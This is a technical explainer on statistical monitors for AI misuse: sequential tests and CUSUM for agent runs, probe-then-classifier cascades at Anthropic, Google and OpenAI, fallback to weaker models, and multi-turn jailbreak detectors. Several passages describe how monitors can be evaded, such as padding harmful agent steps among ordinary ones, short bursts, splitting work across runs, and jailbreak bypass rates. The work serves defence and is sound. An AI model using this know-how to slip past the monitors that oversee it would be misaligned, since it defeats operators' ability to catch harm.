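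The gambler's money at each step is the likelihood ratio of the run so far, so the SPRT's running total is the logarithm of an e-process. An operator who uses only an upper boundary of log(1/α) can check the total after every step, pause, and resume because something seemed odd, without raising the false alarm rate above α. By contrast, *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that the guarantees of ordinary fixed-sample tests fail when the data influence the decision to stop.

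CUSUM does not have this protection because it resets its total to zero whenever the total would fall below zero. Each reset is like giving a losing gambler new money, so a harmless run that continues long enough will eventually trigger an alarm. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) acknowledges that this floor at zero separates its monitor from a true e-process. An operator therefore has to choose between limiting the chance of ever flagging a harmless run and noticing a late change quickly. The limit makes sense for a short run with a definite end. For an account that may stay open for years, it is more practical to accept occasional false alarms and control how often they happen.

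The protection an e-process provides can also reduce its sensitivity. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an operator who commits to a maximum number of steps can use a lower boundary than 1/α, but may lose control of the error rate by monitoring past that maximum. An e-process can also be valid without being useful. For example, a gambler who never bets always has one unit of money and so never raises any alarm, true or false.

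### Choosing the next check

Besides deciding when to stop, the operator can use the evidence to choose which check to run next or how often to check. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes an early industrial version designed by H. F. Dodge. An inspector examines every item on a production line until a set number in a row are free of defects, and then examines only a fraction. If one of these is defective, the inspector goes back to examining every item.

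In 1959 Chernoff extended Wald's work to cases where the experimenter chooses each experiment based on earlier results. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models that classify a case as one of two types. The models differ in price, response time and accuracy on each type. The operator adds each answer's log-likelihood ratio to a running total and stops once the probability of a wrong decision is low enough.

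Li and colleagues prove that two models are almost enough to minimise cost, however many are available. One is the most economical for confirming that a case is of the first type, and the other for confirming that it is of the second. At each step, the operator queries the model for whichever type currently seems more likely. As the tolerated error shrinks, the cost of this policy approaches the lowest possible cost. An optimal policy may need every available model, but the extra saving becomes relatively small.

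Two hypothetical checks that take equal resources to run show why specialized checks help. The strict check rarely raises false alarms, and the sensitive check rarely misses harm. The last two columns show how much each result adds, on average, to the evidence for the correct answer.

| Check | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Evidence per use if harmful | Evidence per use if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
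| Strict | 60% | 1% | 2.09 | 0.86 |
| Sensitive | 99% | 40% | 0.86 | 2.09 |

A flag from the strict check is strong evidence of harm, and the absence of a flag from the sensitive check is strong evidence that an exchange is harmless. Under Li and colleagues' policy, the operator should use the sensitive check, which clears harmless cases fastest, and switch to the strict check only once harm is more likely than not. In the running example, an exchange that the first monitor flags is still more than 99% likely to be harmless, so the next check should be the sensitive one. Even two flags from the monitors raise the probability of harm to only 45%, which is still too low to switch.

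Relying on one model can be expensive. Suppose two models cost the same to query, and each is five times as informative about one type of case as about the other. In this example, the best policy with a single model costs three times as much as the policy with both. Deciding in advance how many times to query each model is also wasteful. When each answer is only slightly informative and the tolerated error is very small, the best fixed plan costs four times as much as the best sequential one. A fixed plan needs enough queries to make it unlikely that misleading answers will produce the wrong final result, and the operator pays for all of them even when the first few answers are enough to decide.

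Li and colleagues also tested the policy with 18 language models that judged whether solutions to university mathematics problems were correct. At strict error tolerances, its cost was mostly within a few per cent of a near-optimal benchmark. However, they measured each model's accuracy and then simulated its answers as independent draws, so the experiment did not test whether real answers are independent. A model that misjudges a case may well misjudge it again when asked a second time, and the studies of correlated errors described earlier suggest that other models may misjudge it too. An operator who multiplied the likelihood ratios of such answers as if they were independent would become confident much too soon.

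### When one step makes the next more likely to fire

The steps of a single run share a task, a context and often the same files, so a harmless cause can set off the detector repeatedly. Suppose the detector still fires on 5% of all steps in harmless runs, but after firing on one step it fires on the next 70% of the time because the suspicious-looking file is still in view. It would then fire on all of the first five steps in about 1.2% of harmless runs, compared with about 3 in 10 million if the steps were independent. The 1.2% alone is 12 times the error rate the operator agreed to tolerate for the whole run.

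In the gambling version, a bet placed just after a firing now returns on average about 3 units for each unit staked in a harmless run, so the odds are no longer fair. The steps of an e-process can depend on each other, but the odds must be fair at every step, given everything that has happened so far. The operator should restore fair odds by comparing how often the detector fires again after an earlier firing in harmful runs and in harmless ones. If the figures are 80% and 70%, a repeated firing has a likelihood ratio of 1.14 instead of 4 and adds almost no evidence.

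Mild dependence may do less damage. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) used the SPRT to decide when several language models had debated a question long enough. In simulations with a tolerated error of 5%, the rate of wrong stops was 1.5% when the scores from successive rounds were independent and 6.5% when their correlation was 0.6. Morandi concludes that the test remains a useful approximation. But those debates lasted at most eight rounds, and a cluster of false alarms has many more chances to occur in a long agent run.

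Operators can also set the boundary from past runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) records the highest total that each successful agent run reaches and chooses a boundary that few of them exceed. This preserves any dependence within real runs and avoids relying on Ville's inequality when the likelihood ratios are only estimates, but it still requires future runs to resemble past ones.

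### When harmful runs look different from what the operator expected

The SPRT and CUSUM both depend on knowing how a harmful run behaves, which is hard to establish for rare or new kinds of misuse. In the example, the total rises on average only if the detector fires on more than about 11% of steps. A subtler harmful run that sets it off on 8% of steps still produces more firings than a harmless run, but the total falls by about 0.05 per step on average. The SPRT would usually clear such a run, and CUSUM would take more than 1,000 steps on average to raise an alarm, instead of about 49.

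*Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that most analyses of a CUSUM built for the wrong kind of change assume the total still rises after the change. Their reassuring results therefore do not cover the subtler run, where the total may not rise.

An operator who is unsure how often the detector fires in a harmful run can split the money across several bets. Ramdas and colleagues call this the *method of mixtures*. Suppose half the money backs a firing rate of 20% and the other half backs 8%. The combined bet is still fair in a harmless run, so the limit on false alarms holds. If the true rate is 20%, the operator loses at most half the winnings, which delays the alarm by about 5 steps. If the true rate is 8%, the total now rises, but it takes about 940 steps to reach the boundary of 1,000. A better way of betting cannot make up for this delay, because a detector with that firing rate barely distinguishes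 harmful steps from harmless ones.

A detector may also provide no information in a new setting. In Morandi's experiments, another language model scored how closely the debaters agreed. On school mathematics problems, the debates ended after an average of 1.01 rounds and used about a quarter as many model calls as debates with five fixed rounds, with accuracy of 97% instead of 99%. On a multiple-choice exam, the scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the running total of evidence hardly changed. There, 99.5% of the debates ran to the eight-round limit, and they used about twice as many model calls as the fixed debates. A sudden rise in undecided cases is therefore a useful warning that the detector needs attention.

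### Attackers who pace themselves

An attacker can create the same difficulty deliberately by mixing harmful steps with ordinary ones. If an agent takes four harmless steps for every harmful one, the detector fires on about 8% of steps overall. CUSUM in the example takes more than 1,000 steps to detect that rate, and by then the agent would have taken more than 200 harmful steps.

Short bursts of activity are also hard to catch. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* points out that the usual measures of delay may not suit a short-lived change, because an alarm raised after the change has ended can be as bad as no alarm. An agent that copies a password file in three steps and then returns to normal work may finish before any running total has time to rise.

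Padding uses the attacker's time and computing power, and operators can make it less effective by not counting steps that cannot do harm. In the gambling version, this means betting only when an agent is about to send data, delete files or change permissions. The operator has to decide whether to count a step before seeing its score, because leaving out only reassuring scores would make the odds unfair. The attacker can still spread harmful steps over many separate runs, each starting with a total of zero.

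## Cheap checks that call in expensive ones for a single output

When a monitor judges a single reply, the only evidence available may be a score that takes almost no compute and a verdict from a large model that takes a lot. A *cascade* is a chain of classifiers in which a low-compute classifier is run on every case and selected cases are passed to one that uses more compute. Its designer has to decide which cases to pass on and what to do when the two classifiers disagree.

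### The face detector of 2001

A face detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001 made cascades popular. To find faces of any size in a photograph, a program has to examine hundreds of thousands of patches, nearly all of which contain no face. Viola and Jones used a chain of small classifiers, starting with one that checked only two simple patterns of light and dark. The program discarded a patch as soon as it failed a stage, and counted it as a face only if it passed every stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites the detector as a forerunner of the system it describes.

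The individual stages can be quite poor. Suppose that each of ten stages keeps 99% of the faces that reach it and passes 30% of the non-faces. Then

share of faces kept = 0.99^10 ≈ 90%

share of non-faces passed = 0.30^10 ≈ 6 in a million

This is the product rule for serial testing. It holds even if the stages' errors are not independent, because each stage's rate is measured only on the patches that reach it. Viola and Jones trained each stage to reject non-faces that the earlier stages had wrongly passed. The chain also needs little computation, because each stage rejects 70% of the non-faces that reach it, so the average non-face goes through only about 1.4 of the ten stages.

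As in any serial test, later stages cannot recover a face that an earlier one discarded. If each stage kept 95% of faces instead of 99%, the ten together would keep only 60%. Designers therefore set the early stages to pass almost anything that might be a face and accept many false alarms there.

A chain of this kind also discards how easily a patch passed each stage, so the tenth stage treats a patch that barely passed the first nine the same as one that passed them all easily. Two designs from 2005 fixed this by carrying the score forward. In Bourdev and Brandt's *soft cascade*, each small classifier adds to a running total, and the program discards a patch only if the total falls below a limit for that point in the chain. Strong early evidence can make up for a weak result later. WaldBoost, by Šochman and Matas, sets the limits using the sequential probability ratio test. It estimates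 from training examples how common each running total is among faces and non-faces, so it does not have to assume the classifiers are independent. A rejection is still final in both designs, but one unlucky result is less likely to cause it.

### Which cases to pass on

The obvious rule is to send the most suspicious cases to the expensive model, often called the *expert*. Another is to send the most uncertain cases, on the grounds that a second opinion is wasted where the first check is almost sure to be right. A more demanding rule is to send the cases where the expert is likely to correct the cheap model.

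McKenzie and colleagues tested the uncertainty rule. Their probe used the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, to detect "high-stakes" conversations, where the model's answer could have serious consequences. This category includes ordinary medical questions, so it is much broader than misuse. They trained the probe on synthetic conversations and measured its *AUROC* on six other datasets. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes case scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

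The probe's average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models that need about a million times as much computation. With false alarms limited to 1% of low-stakes cases, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. A probe like this would be a poor basis for refusing requests, but it can still serve as a first check.

For the cascade, McKenzie and colleagues ranked a batch of conversations by probe score, sent a fixed share from around the median to a language model, and averaged the model's scores with the probe's. With one 8-billion-parameter model, scoring 40% of the conversations this way worked as well as using the model alone on all of them. Adding the probe did not improve on the largest language model tested, but the cascade came close to that model's performance with a fraction of the computing. Sending conversations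 from the middle of the ranking worked more consistently than sending those with the highest or lowest scores.

This last result probably would not hold in real traffic. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score was close to the boundary between the two classes. In the running example, only 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, so an exchange with a median score is almost certainly fine. The doubtful exchanges are near the top of the ranking, and the uncertainty rule and the suspicion rule therefore select almost the same ones. McKenzie and colleagues also advise against using the median rule in deployment, but their reason is that a high-stakes label would be a reason to look further rather than a final verdict.

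### When doubt is a good guide

In 2023, Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out when the uncertainty rule is good enough, in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* If all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to call the expert when

chance the expert is right − chance the cheap check is right > cost of the call

with the cost measured in errors. The uncertainty rule looks only at the second term. It works as well as the best rule if ranking cases by the cheap check's doubt puts them in the same order as ranking them by the expert's advantage. That is true, for example, if the expert is equally accurate on every case.

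Suppose the cheap check has a 60% chance of being right about one message and the expert has a 62% chance. On a second message, their chances are 80% and 99%. The uncertainty rule sends only the first message to the expert, which raises the chance of a correct answer by 2 percentage points. Sending the second would have raised it by 19.

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which the uncertainty rule does badly: when the expert is good at only some kinds of case, when the labels are noisy, and when the data change between training and use. All three are common in AI monitoring. With noisy labels, part of the doubt comes from the case itself, and no classifier can remove it. For example, a request to find the flaws in a program may come from its owner or from a thief, and a larger model reading the same words may be no better at telling which.

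### Predicting whether the expert will help

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, tried to estimate the expert's advantage directly. They define the *delegation value* of a case as

probability the expert gives to the correct answer − probability the probe gives to the correct answer

An operator can calculate this only when the correct answer is known. Pona and colleagues therefore calculated it for 1,380 labelled conversations and trained another probe to predict it from the model's activations. The system calls the expert when the predicted value is above a threshold. It can decide on each message as it arrives, while the median rule has to rank a whole batch first.

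Two of their examples show how the uncertainty rule fails. In the first, the probe correctly scored notes on a wrist scan as low-stakes, but the rule called the expert, which wrongly scored them as high-stakes and would have made the result worse. In the second, the probe wrongly scored a conversation about damaging someone's car, but the rule did not call the expert because the probe's confidence was high. The delegation-value probe made the right choice about calling the expert both times.

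The main experiment used 1,586 test conversations from four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets. The probes read a small Llama model, and the expert was the much larger Gemma-3-27B. When the system could send up to 35% of conversations to the expert, the new method's AUROC was 4.0 points higher than the median rule's, and its accuracy was 2.8 points higher. The advantage remained when both methods combined the scores in the same way, so most of it seems to come from better choices about which conversations to send.

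Pona and colleagues then replaced the expert with the small Llama model itself, which was less accurate than the probe. At a 35% budget, the gains were 4.4 points of AUROC and 6.6 points of accuracy. On average, consulting the weak expert made results worse in all four datasets, but the new method found a minority of cases in each where it helped. When allowed to send 80% of conversations to the expert, the method still sent only about 35%, because further calls did not improve the results.

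A fixed quota keeps sending cases to the expert even when review no longer helps. If the operator must send a set share of cases and accept the expert's verdict on them, a larger budget eventually makes the system worse, and at 100% the weak expert decides every case. Performance fell in this way even under an idealised rule that ranked the cases by their real delegation values. Averaging the two scores limits the damage, but the operator still pays for every useless call. A company that promises to review a fixed percentage of its traffic should check that the lowest-ranked cases in the quota still benefit from review.

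The method can also aim for a minimum accuracy and use as few calls as possible. Pona and colleagues set a target of 80% accuracy and allowed a 10% chance of missing it. Over 500 random divisions of the data, the system missed the target in 5.6% of trials, while choosing the threshold that seemed to meet it with the fewest calls missed it in 43.6%. But the system sent an average of 45% of cases to the expert instead of 21%, and in a third of the trials it could not certify any threshold. The guarantee also assumes that future traffic resembles the labelled cases, and attackers have a strong incentive to make it differ.

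Delegation value weights all errors equally, so an operator for whom some errors are worse than others would need to adjust it before using it. In the running example, correcting a miss is worth 1,000 times as much as correcting a false block. That operator could instead train the probe to predict the expected gain in net benefit. The probe would then call the expert about many exchanges that the cheap check was probably right to pass.

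### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons requests

Cunningham and colleagues tested a cascade on a real service and under sustained attack. Their starting design had one classifier for the user's request and another for the reply. They replaced these with an *exchange classifier*, a single model that reads the reply together with the request. It was harder to get past but used 50% more computing. To reduce the computing needed, they added a model about a third of its size, which read all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the exchange classifier.

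This first cascade saved less than one might expect. If reading everything with the larger model costs 1, the cascade costs

cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first check uses about 77% of the computing, so sending fewer cases to the second check would save little. The whole system used 5.4 times less computing than the original exchange classifier, but a more efficient second-stage model alone cut computing by a factor of three.

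The final version's first check is a probe, which reuses calculations the protected model has already made. In the paper's example, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the computing needed falls to roughly 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure. Overall, the final version uses about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the original two-classifier design. Anthropic estimates that it uses about 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

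The probe is hard to train because it scores the reply while the model is writing it. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the parts where the probe was most confident of harm, so that it could treat a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger the probe. Removing either step made the probe worse.

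When the probe passes an exchange on, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are *logits*, the logarithms of estimated odds. Suppose the system refuses at a final score of 1. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.3 and the system refuses, even though the classifier rated the exchange harmless. If the probe gives only 1 and the classifier score is the same, the final score is −0.35 and the reply goes through. A strict serial rule, which refuses only when both checks flag an exchange, would let both through.

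The formula works much like a two-stage soft cascade. Because the weights are nearly equal, it ranks exchanges in nearly the same order as adding the scores would. The strength of the first warning therefore counts in the final decision, but only once, because the second classifier scores the exchange without using the probe's score.

The weighting can pass some of the probe's bias on to users. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, and its score makes up slightly more than half of the final verdict. If the score decided only which requests got a second check, scientists would not notice the bias.

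Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, without acting on its verdicts. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, or fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges that the probe escalated. The table compares the four designs. A "serious bypass" is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

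| Design | Relative computing | Share of real traffic refused | Attack queries | Serious bypasses | Bypasses per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Small model, then large model | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

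The system certainly saves computing, but how much it reduces refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported for its first classifiers, a reduction of 87%. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that older design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the reduction about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the cascade it replaced.

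The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. Paid testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious bypass, but no universal one that worked on all eight questions. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found three to four serious bypasses on average in the same number of queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the previous cascade's rate, they would have found fewer than two on average, so the last two rows are too close to separate. The rewards, the questions and the protected model also varied between rounds. Testers in the reward programme found no universal bypass against the previous cascade either, but experts outside the programme later did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

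Still, to be worthwhile, the cascade only had to match the exchange classifier's security with a small fraction of the compute, and nothing in these results suggests that it falls short. The early misses that worried designers of face detectors seem to be rare here, probably because the probe sends about 100 times as many exchanges for a closer check as the system finally refuses.

### Google's probes and OpenAI's topic filter

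Google also uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested allows a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model. Anthropic's system runs a second check however high the probe's score is. Google's design avoids language model calls for high-scoring prompts, but it can't correct false alarms that score above the upper threshold.

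In the tests, sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade of the two can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash raised the error rate again, because its mistakes began to replace the probe's correct answers. This agrees with Pona and colleagues' findings, although here Flash was more accurate overall than the probe. Kramár and colleagues warn that the margins of error in these tests are wide and mostly overlap.

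Their error rate is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as misses. This agrees with the running example, even though a miss there is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, because harmless exchanges in the example are about 10,000 times as common as harmful ones. A rise of one percentage point in the false positive rate therefore does ten times as much damage as the same rise in the miss rate.

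The tests also show how a first check can fail on a whole class of cases. A simple probe that averaged its score over the entire prompt missed 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts, because the harmless text lowered the average. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 6% of them. But in a cascade built on that probe, most of these prompts would probably never have reached Flash, since the system allows prompts with low scores. A redesigned probe that picks out the most suspicious short stretch of text missed 3%. Operators should therefore measure the first check's miss rate separately for each kind of traffic, because an overall average can hide a high miss rate on one kind, which the second check can't correct.

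OpenAI's pipeline for GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, begins with a topic classifier. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it checks for subject matter, while their own first stage checks for attempts to get past the safeguards.

| System | First check | What goes to the second check | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probe on the exchange | Exchanges with a high score | Fine-tuned small model, combined with the probe |
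| Google | Probe on the prompt | Prompts with a middling score | General language model with instructions |
| OpenAI | Topic classifier | Everything on a sensitive topic | Reasoning model |

A topic filter has a simpler job than a harm detector, so it can miss very little, but it does almost nothing to reduce false alarms. Suppose that 2% of messages concern biology, and that a reasoning model reading every message would wrongly flag 0.1% of them, all about biology. If a topic filter passes only the biology messages to the reasoning model, the model reads 98% fewer messages but raises the same false alarms. This is an extreme case of two checks sharing mistakes, since the filter also selects every harmless message that the reasoning model flags. The filter is still worth having for the computing it saves, but the operator should not treat "about biology" and "flagged" as two independent signs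 of harm.

A topic filter also sends a biology student's homework to the reasoning model every time. This doesn't harm the student as long as the second check is fast and accurate. If the company later counted how often each account triggered the first stage, most of the triggers would come from biologists.

### Sending a request to a weaker model

After flagging an output, a system has options besides answering and refusing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user each time. Anthropic called this a far better experience than an outright refusal and reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch.

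A milder response changes the probability at which an operator should act. Let k be the cost of a switch to a harmless user, as a share of the cost of a refusal. Let r be the share of the harm that the switch prevents. By the same reasoning as for the cut-off for blocking, switching is better than answering normally when

odds of harm > (k / r) × (C / B)

and refusing is better than switching when

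odds of harm > ((1 − k) / (1 − r)) × (C / B)

Suppose that in the running example, switching to the weaker model inconveniences a harmless user a fifth as much as a refusal and prevents 95% of the harm. The operator should then switch models when the odds are above about 1 to 4,750 and refuse when they are above about 1 to 62. An exchange that the first monitor flags has odds of 1 to 111, so it should go to the weaker model. If the second monitor clears it, the odds fall to 1 to 1,100, which was too low to justify a refusal but is high enough to justify a switch. The next table again assumes that the monitors' errors are independent.

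| Response to exchanges that the first monitor flags | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| Refuse them all | 80,001 |
| Run the second check, refuse if it flags, otherwise answer normally | 80,890 |
| Send them all to the weaker model | 83,500 |
| Run the second check, refuse if it flags, otherwise send to the weaker model | 87,460 |

The second check adds more when a weaker model is available. It improves on the best result possible without it by about 3,960, compared with about 890 when the only choices were refusing and answering. The gain is larger because a second flag justifies a firmer response, and a clear result no longer means giving up all protection.

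This reasoning supports the wide *safety margin* around Anthropic's classifiers, because a less inconvenient switch can be justified by a lower probability of harm. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The calculation depends heavily on r, which varies by request. If the weaker model is nearly as useful to an attacker, a switch prevents little harm. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from finding. Anthropic then found that Opus 4.8 and several other models could identify the same ones. For requests like those, a switch to Opus 4.8 inconveniences legitimate users and hardly slows an attacker. In the example, if a switch prevented only half of the harm, the cut-off for refusing would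 fall to 1 to 625, and the operator should refuse every exchange that the first monitor flags. Fallback models also improve, so a company has to keep measuring how much harm a switch prevents.

Improving a classifier can help users more than softening the response to its flags. At first, Fable 5 switched models for almost any biology question. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should catch, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's own tests, switches on biology questions fell by about 85%. The classifier still catches dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, so Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research.

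By autumn 2026, which weaker model took over depended on the topic. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that biology and chemistry requests go to Claude Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may also refuse. Users who prefer the pause described earlier can turn off automatic switching. For software that calls the model directly, switching is off unless the customer sets it up.

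Anthropic normally does not charge for a request that it blocks before the model has written anything. It does charge if the request involves biology, an attempt to copy the model's abilities, or the development of advanced AI models, to make organised attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It chose these areas because its false positive rates are lowest there. That is sensible, since a user charged for a wrongly blocked request loses money as well as the answer.

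The hidden safeguards mentioned earlier applied to requests about developing advanced AI models. According to the system card that Willison quotes, these safeguards limited the model's effectiveness instead of switching to another model. Anthropic later made these requests switch models visibly as well, and Fortune (2026) reported that direct customers would also receive a reason. A visible switch helps attackers locate the boundary, but it also lets legitimate users notice and report mistakes. Without those reports, a company can easily underestimate how many false alarms it has.

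Even visible switching between models makes a model harder to assess. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because the system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. The organisations' scores would have partly measured Opus 4.8, the weaker model.

Some customers can avoid the switch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions describes one model released as Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards for general use, and as Mythos 5.1, which has fewer. Vetting customers lowers the odds of harm before any check runs, so the same flag justifies a milder response when the user is an approved security firm than when the user is unknown.

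After one flag triggers a switch, the conversation also stays on the weaker model until the user changes back. Anthropic warns that even an innocent message may then trigger the same safeguard again, because the classifiers check the whole conversation, which still includes the original request.

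## Carrying suspicion through a conversation or an agent's run

A suspicious step is a reason to judge later steps in the same conversation or run more strictly if the same cause is likely to affect them. An agent that has obeyed instructions hidden in a web page may keep obeying them, and a user who has asked for one part of a forbidden recipe may ask for the next. But if a monitor flagged a command only because a harmless file had an alarming name, the flag is almost no evidence about later commands that don't involve that file.

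Memory of earlier steps doesn't always help. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict from an unfinished agent run whether it would end in failure, and compared a network that carries a memory from step to step with one that doesn't. The memory improved the ranking of risky runs on two benchmarks, by 2.4 and 0.5 percentage points, but worsened it on the other two, by 2.4 and 1.8 points.

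### Combining the scores of many steps

The simplest rule is to use the maximum, flagging a run as soon as any step's score reaches the threshold. This works for one disastrous command, but every step adds another chance of a false alarm. Averaging the scores avoids that problem but creates a worse one, because a hundred harmless steps can mask a single terrible one. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) uses the 95th percentile of the step scores as a compromise, which discards the occasional badly wrong score. In a run of 200 steps, however, it also discards the ten highest scores, so a theft that takes three steps would not affect the result.

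Averages have another weakness, which Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, states as a theorem. If every step has the same score, the average equals that score however long the run lasts. Twenty suspicious messages in a row then look no worse than one. Corll wanted a formula for software that sits between an application and a language model and has to decide without calling a model itself. It matches each message against lists of suspicious phrases and computes

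score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages with a match + bonuses

The software gives bonuses for messages that match several kinds of pattern, scores that keep rising, and repeated attempts at nearly the same message. It blocks the request when the score reaches 0.7.

The table compares the rules on four invented runs of 100 steps. The peak-plus-accumulation column leaves out the bonuses. The last column shows the highest value CUSUM reaches. CUSUM is a running total that adds each step's score, subtracts 0.1 per step, and never falls below zero.

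| Run | Maximum | Average | 95th percentile | Peak plus accumulation | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at 0.9, the rest at 0 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Ten steps at 0.5, evenly spread | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| Ten steps at 0.5 in a row | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 4.0 |
| Every step at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 40 |

Only CUSUM separates ten suspicious steps in a row from ten scattered ones. Peak plus accumulation catches a run in which every step is mildly suspicious, but it uses the share of matching messages instead of their number. An attacker whose messages each score 0.5 can stay below 0.7 by keeping the share that match below 44%.

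In Corll's test, the formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. Nearly all the harmless conversations were real, but Corll assembled most of the attacks from sentences in the categories that the software looks for. The formula caught nothing on two other datasets, where attackers steer the conversation gradually in innocent language, because it can only add up pattern matches.

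A run can also produce several kinds of evidence at each step. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* keeps separate CUSUM totals for the content of an agent's output, the model's uncertainty and the details of its actions. The alarm depends on the highest of the three, because an average would dilute a change that appears in only one.

Another rule, the "noisy-or" that *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses, treats each step's score as the probability that the step is bad. In its standard form, it assumes the steps are independent and calculates the chance that at least one is bad. A long run can therefore get a high score just because of its length. If every step in a harmless run of 200 scores 1%, the combined score is 87%.

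Some test sets would hide this fault. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) point out that in one collection of conversations, every gradual attack has three user messages and every comparison conversation has one, so a program that only counted messages would get a perfect score. They therefore built a benchmark in which all conversations have the same number of turns.

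The remaining option is to have a language model reread the whole history at each step. This can reveal a connection between two messages that adding up separate scores would miss. It also takes a lot of computing, because rereading everything after each of 100 messages means processing 5,050 messages in total, unless the system can reuse earlier work. In tests of the defence in *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the history check took about 10 seconds per turn with one small model and 17 with another, which was most of the defence's total delay.

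Rereading doesn't guarantee that the monitor uses what it reads. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent runs of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short runs did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-run results predicted this. A company whose agents work for hours should test its monitors on runs of that length.

### SafeDream's middle zone

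*SafeDream*, a detector from April 2026, looks for *jailbreaks* (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) that develop over several messages. At each turn, a small network computes a risk score from the model's internal activations. A running total, or CUSUM, adds up these scores after subtracting the level typical of harmless conversations. The system raises an alarm if the total is above an upper limit, does nothing if it is below a lower one, and runs an extra check if it is between the two.

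When the running total is between the limits, the system simulates how the conversation might continue. It runs eight three-turn continuations with messages drawn from known attacks and eight more with harmless messages. If the attack versions increase the total much more than the harmless versions do, the system raises the alarm early.

When the researchers simulated only attacks, without harmless continuations for comparison, the false positive rate on their main dataset rose from 7.9% to 25.6%. Almost any conversation could go wrong if the next three messages were attacks, so checking only whether harm is possible provides little evidence.

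On three datasets, the alarm came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied. Five ordinary filters that judged each turn separately raised the alarm, on average, after the model had complied. Removing the running total moved the alarm to 1.49 turns before compliance and raised the share of attacks caught on the main dataset from 88.7% to 93.8%, but false alarms rose from 7.9% to 13.8%. The running total therefore delayed the alarm by about a third of a turn and prevented over 40% of the false alarms.

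The full system had false positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0% on the three datasets. With the main dataset's error rates, it would catch about 89 of the 100 attacks in the running example's million conversations and flag about 79,000 harmless ones. Roughly 1 alarm in 900 would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, about 8% of conversations would have to be attacks.

Real traffic could produce fewer false alarms, because the harmless test conversations cover the same sensitive topics as the attacks and most real conversations don't. It could also produce more, because a language model wrote the harmless conversations and the researchers replaced any that safety classifiers flagged, which removed some of the hardest cases. The main dataset's conversations also average only about five turns. At these rates, the alarm makes more sense as a trigger for a stronger classifier than as a reason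 to refuse. It would pass on about 8% of conversations, a similar share to the first stages of the cascades described earlier.

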